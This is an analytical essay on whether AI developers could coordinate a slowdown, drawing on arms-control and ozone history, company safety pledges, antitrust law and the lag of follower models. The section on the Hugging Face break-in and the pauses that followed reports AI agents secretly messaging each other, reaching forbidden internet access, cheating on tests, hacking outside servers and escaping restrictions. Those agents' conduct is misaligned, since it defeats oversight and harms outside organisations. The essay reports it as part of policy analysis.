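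One holdout was enough to defeat the plan, because anyone can use a published fact. In stag hunt terms, Joliot thought *p*, the chance that the others would withhold their results, was low. Weart suggests that the French might have found the scheme more plausible if Fermi or Bohr had written to them. Szilard wanted the Americans to stay silent anyway. They could then read Joliot's results while he couldn't read theirs, and Szilard thought this would force Joliot to join them. Columbia published instead, so nobody tested Szilard's prediction.

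Scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission only when war broke out in September 1939. In the United States, which was still neutral, the government left the matter to the physicists. In June 1940 Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to his committee before printing them. He told the editors he expected to publish the papers eventually with their original dates, so authors would lose less credit by waiting. Within a few weeks the committee controlled everything American physicists published on fission.

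Fermi had by then reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that carbon would work in a reactor. German scientists got this measurement wrong and turned from carbon to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. The secrecy may therefore have slowed the German programme. But the physicists who kept quiet about fission went on studying it, so the episode shows that competitors can agree to withhold knowledge from an enemy, but is little evidence of whether they would agree to stop the research.

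### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that Britain's draft also banned research and provided for inspections, but that the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons. At the end of 1971, a few months before signing, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its programme.

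The Soviet biological weapons programme came to include 40 to 50 facilities, some of which could have produced thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order to start. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that it had 25,000 to 32,000 staff at its peak, while a review of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), gives 65,000. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to serve civilian medicine.

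Outsiders had a strong clue in 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk. The accident killed at least 68 people, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Moscow blamed tainted meat, and nobody could prove otherwise without a right to inspect the plant. Proof came in October 1989, more than 14 years after the convention took effect. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and revealed a programme ten times as large as Western intelligence had estimated, as FAS reports.

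The violation continued even after this. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) published internal documents in which Soviet officials discussed how to respond. When the foreign ministry suggested a little more openness in January 1990, the defence minister objected that this would contradict all earlier Soviet denials. The American and British ambassadors protested in May, and the official in charge of the arms industry sent President Gorbachev a misleading account of the programme. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions over the next year or so when Western leaders and diplomats pressed Moscow, without success. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. Three Russian military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014, and nobody outside Russia could say when, or whether, all the work had stopped.

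Fear of the United States only partly explains why Moscow cheated. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, gives much of the responsibility to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the leadership. Soviet biology had fallen far behind after decades of political interference, and Ovchinnikov used the promise of new weapons to get money for genetic engineering. A government may therefore break an agreement partly because its own scientists or companies benefit from the forbidden work. After the United States ended its biological weapons programme, American agencies also used a double agent to tell Moscow that the programme was secretly continuing. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that the false information had not influenced their decision, but a country that spreads such stories makes its own compliance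 harder to believe.

The convention did not fail completely. The United States continued to renounce biological weapons even after Pasechnik's revelations, and Leitenberg finds that virtually no weapons or expertise spread from the Soviet programme to other countries. But biological weapons were of limited use to a country with nuclear ones, so the Americans lost little by being the only side to comply. A developer that discovered a rival's secret AI project might lose much more by continuing to comply alone.

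### Fewer nuclear states than Kennedy feared

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said that he could imagine 15, 20 or 25 having them in the 1970s, as Gard (2012), in *JFK’s Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*, quotes him. Today there are nine. Kennedy relied on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which named eight countries that might acquire them by 1973. Lavoy (2004), in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*, reproduces most of its estimates:

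| | Years to a first test (1963 estimate) | Motivation (1963 estimate) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| **China** | 0–1 | High | Tested in 1964 |
| **Israel** | 2–3 | Moderate to high | Built weapons but has never confirmed it |
| **Sweden** | 2–3 | Unclear | Gave up its programme |
| **India** | 4–5 | Low, but depends on China | Tested in 1974 |
| **West Germany** | 4–5 | Moderate | Built none |
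| **Japan** | 5–6 | Very low, but depends on China | Built none |
| **Australia** | Unclear | Low | Built none |
| **South Africa** | Not in the table | Not in the table | Built six, then dismantled them |

Half of the eight states the study named built nuclear weapons, though not all by 1973. Pakistan and North Korea, which it did not name, later built them too. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, did not stop the most determined states. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea joined in 1985, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. But about 190 states are members, and several that could build nuclear weapons have gone without them for more than half a century.

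The treaty was only partly responsible for the slower spread of nuclear weapons. American intelligence concluded in 1985 that the main reason was that governments had wanted the bomb less than analysts once thought. Costs had also risen and the expected gains had fallen, partly because the two superpowers were working together against proliferation. They did so despite disagreeing about almost everything else, which offers some hope that Washington and Beijing could cooperate on AI.

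Several other measures helped, though it is hard to say how much each contributed. American security guarantees gave West Germany and Japan less reason to build their own weapons. Suppliers could refuse to help, as the Soviet Union and China did when Egypt asked them for nuclear arms in the 1960s. Supplier controls became stricter after India made its first explosive with the help of supposedly peaceful facilities, but they had limits. In 1966, American intelligence expected South Africa to need substantial outside help, and Lavoy notes that this underestimated what the country could do on its own. The United States also pressured South Korea and Taiwan into abandoning weapons work, which it could do because both depended on American protection.

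Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) make cheating slower and riskier, but they depend on access. They missed most of Iraq's secret programme before the Gulf War of 1991 because they visited only the sites that Iraq had declared. In Iran, inspectors have lost sight of the programme even though the country remains a member. Israel and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and inspectors had not been back to them by November 2026, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. The agency believed that Iran had 972 pounds of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from weapons grade, and it did not know the exact location of one enrichment plant. TRT World's *After suspending cooperation with IAEA, what’s next for Iran* reports an American claim that the strikes set Iran back by up to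 two years, but the strikes also left inspectors knowing less about the programme.

La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader asked the authorities to study leaving the NPT, though Iran was still a member. The treaty's 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without agreement on a final document, after a dispute between Iran and the United States (Arms Control Association, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*).

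A nuclear treaty can survive with four nuclear-armed states outside it because each additional arsenal makes the world more dangerous but does not make other states' restraint pointless. MIRI fears that one uncontrolled superintelligence could end human control everywhere. If that is correct, an AI treaty with the same record would have failed.

### Why almost everyone joined the ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam until scientists found that they destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required its members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required rich countries to end almost all production of them by 1996, and poorer countries to do so by 2010. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

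The treaty gave holdouts three reasons to join. First, members agreed to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later to stop selling to them, so a country that stayed out would lose both customers and suppliers. Second, poorer countries originally had ten extra years to meet the targets. Third, from 1990 rich members paid the extra costs of poorer ones through a fund. China and India had both refused to join without such help. The fund started with $160 million for three years, with up to $80 million more set aside in case the two countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Barrett models penalties and payments as separate ways to enlarge a treaty, and this treaty combined them.

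The Montreal Protocol would have cost countries far more if CFCs had been hard to replace. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that the treaty would bring the United States benefits of about $3.6 trillion by 2165, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of about $21 billion. If the United States had cut its CFCs alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion for the same cost. By those estimates, cutting CFCs was the better choice for the United States whatever other countries did, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma.

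The prospect of regulation helped bring about substitutes for CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had largely stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed when it seemed likely again. Once rules were coming, a company with good substitutes could profit from a ban on the old product. Many users also found cheaper solutions than anyone had expected, such as cleaning circuit boards with water. This supports the optimist's case, since the cost of compliance before an agreement may be a poor guide to the cost afterwards.

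The treaty's best-known violation concerned CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make insulating foam. According to countries' own reports, production had almost stopped by 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the American agency NOAA and his colleagues reported that its concentration in the air was falling more slowly than it should. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, after 2012. Investigators from an environmental group then found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternative. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China. China closed illegal production sites, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to about their earlier level.

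| | Soviet biological weapons | CFC-11 |
|---|---|---|
| **Violation began** | 1975, when the treaty took effect | About 2012 |
| **First clear evidence** | 1989 | 2018 |
| **Source of the evidence** | A defector | Air samples |
| **Violation ended** | 1992 at the earliest | About 2019 |

The air samples revealed the violation faster than intelligence agencies had uncovered the Soviet one, and nobody needed permission to enter a factory. Detection still took about six years, and scientists could not locate the source of much of the remaining increase because large parts of the world had no monitoring station nearby. The violation ended quickly partly because the culprits, as far as anyone has shown, were companies breaking Chinese law, so Beijing could act against them without admitting that cheating was state policy.

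### What AI has in common with each case

The ozone treaty had few producers to deal with, violations that left traces in the air, cheap substitutes and a penalty that non-members felt. Nuclear weapons share some of these conditions, because few countries could supply the materials and equipment, and a test is hard to hide. Biological weapons share hardly any, since a civilian laboratory can conceal the work. Advanced AI depends on chips, on model weights (the trained parameters that make up a model) and on algorithms, which differ from one another in the same respects:

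| | AI chips | Model weights | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Few suppliers** | Yes | Only until someone leaks or publishes them | No |
| **Visible violations** | Large data centres, but not small hidden stocks | Rarely | Rarely |
| **Cheap substitutes** | For many uses, but not for frontier training | For many users, but not for a developer trying to lead | None that clearly offers the same capability safely |
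| **Penalty for non-members** | Loss of supply | Loss of access, if no comparable model is public | Very little |

Chips come closest to the nuclear and ozone cases. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips. If they and their governments cooperated, a treaty could deny supplies to a non-member, much as the Montreal Protocol did. The penalty would weaken as the non-member learned to make its own chips, and South Africa's bombs suggest that a determined country might manage alone. Chips also have many harmless uses, so members would have to give up profitable sales to enforce the ban.

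Model weights are more like a culture of bacteria, because a thief needs only one copy and the owner may never notice the theft. Supplier controls can therefore work before a model leaks, but they do little afterwards. Developers of open-weight models give copies away deliberately.

Like the fission results of 1939, a new training method can fit in a short paper or in the memory of an employee who changes jobs, and once a rival learns it, a treaty cannot undo that. Frontier developers already keep many methods secret for commercial reasons, and an agreement could build on that habit as Breit built on the physicists' fear of Germany. But secrecy also makes it harder to check whether a developer has stopped the research it promised to stop. A treaty that capped computing power would have to lower its limits as algorithms improved.

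## What AI companies promised and what they did under pressure

AI developers have made voluntary safety promises since 2023 but have signed no treaty. Outsiders have checked how well the developers kept some of these promises.

### Scoring the promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights from theft and report what their models can and can't do. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

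*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments into 30 indicators. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

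| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | 83% |
| **Anthropic** | 80% |
| **Google** | 77% |
| **Microsoft** | 73% |
| **Amazon, Meta** | 67% |
| **IBM** | 53% |
| **Nvidia, Salesforce** | 50% |
| **Cohere** | 43% |
| **Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI** | 37% |
| **Apple** | 13% |

The companies closest to the frontier did best, which supports the optimistic view. But companies scored highest on the promises that were easiest to keep. All 16 reported what their models can do, which also helps promote the models. On protecting model weights, 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17 per cent. (The paper's results section gives 22.9 per cent, but that doesn't match the individual scores.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government.

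A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its promise. It doesn't prove that the company broke it, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish proof, and companies have good reasons to keep details of their security private. Some points were also generous. For example, Meta earned one for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse. More importantly, none of the eight commitments required a company to slow down, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence of restraint under competition.

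Companies made more demanding promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies, and later 20, agreed to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025, with thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes their commitment "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep a risk below its threshold.

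Many signatories missed that deadline. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported that most of the original 16 had broken at least part of the promise. In March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 11 frameworks, one of them a draft. Nvidia then published one, but by December eight of the 20 signatories had still not done so, including Mistral and all three Chinese companies.

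Publishing a framework is also much easier than following it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria and gave them low scores. They accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but they found many commitments too vague to tell whether a company had kept them. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) credited companies with substantially implementing their frameworks, but it relied on the companies' own survey answers. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had at least promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025).

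### Pledges that depend on rivals

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new version relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

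Other companies had already made some of their safeguards depend on what rivals did. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote in its Preparedness Framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in its framework that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

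In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by adding conditions about competitors. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies for the index, and the highest grade was Anthropic's C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for drastic action and that several reviewers share its concerns. This is a reason to treat the grades with caution, but it matters less for the changes to the pledges, which anyone can check in the companies' published policies.

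Such conditions are defensible, since a careless rival may overtake a careful developer that stops alone. But if a developer must pause only when it has a significant lead, nobody would have to pause in a close race, which is when Armstrong and colleagues expect developers to take the greatest risks.

The clauses at OpenAI and Anthropic describe when a company may do less than it promised. A company could instead promise to pause if its rivals did. In a stag hunt, that promise, if credible, would give each rival more reason to pause.

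### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's safeguards failed badly in the summer of 2026. In an earlier sign of trouble, IT Brief New Zealand reported, an OpenAI model told to post its results only on an internal channel spent about an hour finding a way past its restrictions and then published the results on GitHub.

The break-in at Hugging Face happened during internal tests of how well models could hack. The AI agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They found ways to leave each other messages on one of OpenAI's internal services, and to reach the internet through it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives these dates:

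| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| **12 May** | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| **Late May** | An OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| **4–5 July** | The service fails under the agents' activity, and the security team starts to investigate |
| **8 July** | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the service, and agents get back onto the internet the same day |
| **11–12 July** | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
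| **16 July** | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| **19–20 July** | A security alert leads OpenAI to its own agents |
| **21 July** | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

The agents were mostly trying to cheat on the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Some agents recognised that the others were doing something wrong and refused to take part.

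OpenAI might have prevented the break-in with tools it already had. It was monitoring the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The people who dealt with the failure in early July also didn't know how much the agents had been communicating, although a team had seen signs of it in May. This looks like carelessness rather than a secret breach of a promise. Verification would also have to cover failures like this, because a company can't report a violation its own managers haven't understood.

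### The pauses, and what rivals did meanwhile

OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning, training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced this two-week pause on 18 August. It also attributed the pause to the possibility that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's framework. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that smaller-scale training and work on customer products continued. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer, until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

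In late July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, and it later reported a fourth case. On 31 August, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external hacking tests and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

On 20 September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company again stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and running them internally with tools. It let teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and they succeeded through previously unknown software flaws. Training resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* puts the pause at 11 days. OpenAI now trains its frontier models with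 stored copies of web pages instead of live internet access, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*.

| | Trigger | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, summer** | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| **OpenAI, largest run** | The same | The largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
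| **Anthropic, summer** | Probably its own models' break-ins | External hacking tests and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks |
| **OpenAI, September** | A research model's internet access | Training, evaluation and internal tool use of the most capable models | 11 days |

Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI had also dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within what testers authorised.

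No rival is known to have stopped because OpenAI did. Anthropic's pause overlapped with OpenAI's, but Anthropic had its own incidents to deal with. Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). But Musk's company released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, while OpenAI's largest run was on hold, as 9to5Mac's *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* (2026) reported. OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September, six days after restarting that run, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

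During OpenAI's September pause, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on the 22nd (Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026), and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on the 30th (9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026). These launches show that rivals were willing to take customers while OpenAI was held up. They don't prove that the companies were still training at full speed, because a company can release a model weeks after it finishes training.

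### How much restraint this was

Optimists can fairly say that OpenAI, the most prominent AI company, twice stopped some of its most important work with no guarantee that anyone else would do the same. OpenAI reported great cost and delay. Its new monitoring alone uses about a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitors. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra may be the best example, because OpenAI gave up a planned sale in the same weeks that two rivals released new models. The example is imperfect, since customers might also have rejected a model that exceeded its instructions.

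The pessimist can reply that OpenAI acted only after something had gone wrong, and that its two general pauses in training lasted about 25 days in total, far less than the extra year or two Amodei has in mind. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. By 19 July its agents had taken control of part of the company's research systems, which it needed to repair whatever it thought about the danger to others. Slowing down would be a harder test of restraint if a company's systems were working well and most of the risk fell on other people.

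Both pauses also ended when OpenAI decided it had done enough. In October, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI, published a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. Rivals therefore had no independent confirmation that OpenAI's systems were safe to restart.

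They also had no agreed way to respond. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that companies' policies concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect what companies should do together when prevention fails. It suggests that companies tell each other in advance which events would make them act and how they would decide. If Anthropic and Google had known before July what would make OpenAI stop, and had said how they would respond, OpenAI's pause could have led to a joint one. Instead, each company had to work out its response afterward, while competing for the same customers.

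### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia sent their chief executives, and OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that a company training and deploying frontier models should have:

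1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and they should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
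4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives reports from everyone involved.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, creates no new legal requirements, and has no penalty for companies that ignore it. It also doesn't limit how fast companies can develop AI.

Signatories met White House officials on 3 December and set dates for the first steps, as CNA (2026) reported:

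| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| **31 December 2026** | Form the internal team and hire an external auditor |
| **31 December 2026** | Announce how the company will put its internal controls in place |
| **31 January 2027** | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| **31 January 2027** | Hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance (an aim, not a firm promise) |

These steps improve on the 2023 commitments, which Wang and colleagues criticised for being vague and not assigning anyone to monitor them. By February anyone will be able to ask each company whether it has hired an auditor and whether its board committee has met. It will be much harder to learn whether the controls work well unless the companies publish the auditors' findings.

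The auditor's role is the weakest part of the Accord. A financial auditor checks a company's books against rules that the company did not write. Under the Accord, each company chooses its auditor and is due to hire one a month before its minimum standards have to exist. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" here and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells audits of AI systems and would gain from stricter requirements, but the question is a good one. METR and Redwood's review suggests that outsiders can find serious flaws if a company gives them enough access. The Accord restrains nobody now, but it could help make later commitments verifiable if all six companies gave auditors that much access and let them report openly.

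### What competitors may agree

American antitrust law is one possible reason the companies paused separately. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some of these agreements outright, such as price fixing, but judge most by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. A company that pauses on its own has made no agreement with a rival, so antitrust law did not prevent OpenAI from pausing and would not have prevented Google from pausing too.

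The antitrust risk begins when rivals act together. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists forms of cooperation including joint tests, incident reports, shared safety methods, pooled computing power and a joint pause. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public, possibly because they feared that sharing unreleased ones would attract regulators. A joint pause might be the most useful form of cooperation, but it is legally the hardest case because a court could see it as an agreement between competitors to restrict output, which is one of the main things the Sherman Act exists to prevent.

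AI companies that agreed to slow down for safety reasons might not be able to use those reasons as a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept safety as a reason for suppressing competition. AI companies would have to show that their case was different.

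*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) proposes a narrow change to a law on joint research. That law makes courts weigh a joint project's benefits and limits the damages its members might have to pay, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Congress could allow such agreements when they respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time and are open to review. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could also issue new guidelines to replace those they withdrew in December 2024, or a group of companies could ask the Justice Department for its opinion on a particular plan.

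Many specialists think an antitrust exemption would go too far. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts about one in November. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in official guidance. One warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another argued that the big developers have already shown they won't make safety the priority, so the government should regulate them directly. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse".

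AI companies have begun cooperating on safety without waiting for an antitrust exemption. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that in September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said OpenAI had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks. He said this mattered more than getting an exemption. His account weakens the claim that antitrust law prevents cooperation in general, though he was not describing a joint pause. Kitson also reports that senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff had proposed an exemption for sharing data about biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. That exemption would not cover an agreement to slow down AI development.

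The Accord gives no such protection either. If its signatories agreed at one of their regular meetings to slow down, a customer who claimed to have lost money could still sue them and might win three times the loss. A law ordering them all to slow down would remove that risk, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other.

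## Followers, open-weight developers and non-signatories

An American law that slowed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would not bind Moonshot AI in Beijing, and no law can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. How long the leading developers can slow down without being overtaken therefore depends on how far behind the others are and whether they would slow down too.

### How far behind the followers are

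The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The gap averaged four months. This test favours the followers, because an open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of recalculations that resample the benchmark results. If it has to score higher outright, the gap is six months.

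Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability instead. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese models with older closed ones on 70 short tasks, allowing five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, from the company Z.ai, did about as well as the best models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it. AISI also tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as a model almost seven months older.

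| | Measured on | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Open-weight and closed models, early 2026 (Epoch AI)** | Many benchmarks | 4 months |
| **Open-weight and closed models, 2025 (AISI)** | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| **Open-weight and closed models, July 2026 (AISI)** | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| **Open-weight and closed models, October 2026 (Epoch AI)** | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| **Chinese and American models since 2023 (Epoch AI)** | Many benchmarks | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

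The October figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and is for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. The two organisations used different tests, so this figure doesn't show that the gap widened after July. The last row, from a separate Epoch AI comparison, illustrates that "open-weight" and "Chinese" are different categories, since some Chinese companies keep their best models closed and some American ones publish weights.

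All these figures measure how long ago the leaders were where a follower is now, which may differ from the time the follower needs to reach today's frontier. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) gives an example from a public index on which GLM-5.2 scored 51. A closed model had reached that score 3.4 months earlier, but by the time GLM-5.2 did, the best closed model scored 60. CAISI, an American government centre, likewise judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI says its own figure may be too low because leading companies don't always release their best models and open-weight developers seem to tune theirs more aggressively to public benchmarks. AISI's figure may be slightly too high, since AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models.

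### What a six-month pause would cost

Suppose the leading developers are four months ahead and pause for six months. If the followers, who never agreed to the pause, keep working at the same speed, they catch up after four months and are two months ahead when the leaders restart.

But followers may owe some of their speed to the leaders, and that part would fade during a pause. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, separates a follower's own research from diffusion, meaning whatever it learns from the leader. Its own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month. Diffusion closes a fixed share of what remains, so it shrinks as the follower approaches. If the follower was keeping pace before the pause, and a share *d* of its progress came from diffusion, Gan's simplest formula can be written as

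catch-up time = lead × ln(1/(1 − *d*)) / *d*.

| Share of progress that comes from the leader | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Months to catch up from 4 months behind** | 4.0 | 4.6 | 5.5 | 7.4 | 10.2 |
| **Months to catch up from 7 months behind** | 7.0 | 8.1 | 9.7 | 12.9 | 17.9 |

A four-month lead therefore lasts through a six-month pause only if followers get more than about 58 per cent of their progress from the leaders. In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind, needs 12 months to catch up and gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from diffusion. Gan calculated the 81 per cent from the AI Futures Project's judgement that catching up would take 12 months, not from measurements of diffusion, so the example can't be used as evidence that followers depend on leaders.

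The longer a pause lasts, the faster a follower that breaks the agreement can catch up. In the same example, computing power doubles every six months, even during the pause. A follower that broke the agreement at the start would need 12 months to catch up, but one that broke it after two years would need only 5.7 months. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months if it broke the agreement at the start.

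Gan also compares a pause by the leader alone with one by both sides. If whoever finishes first can end the danger from the other side's AI, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent when both race, 29 per cent when only the leader pauses for 12 months, and 27 per cent when both do. The follower's consent then seems almost unnecessary. Without that assumption, even a two-year pause by both leaves the risk at 79 per cent, because the follower later completes its own, less careful project.

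Milder limits need less cooperation. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety legislation would add 1 to 2 per cent to the cost of training. A country with ten times its rival's computing power could train a model about 9.8 times as large instead of ten. The leaders can therefore carry out tests and file reports with little loss of their lead, whatever the followers do. For stricter limits, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends starting with American companies and moving to international limits as early as possible.

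### How much followers borrow

Followers can get findings, model outputs and chips from the leading countries, but only the findings and outputs would stop coming because the leaders paused. A Chinese company that already has its chips can keep using them. Governments can use followers' dependence on chips to slow them down, but that would be a deliberate policy rather than an automatic result of the pause.

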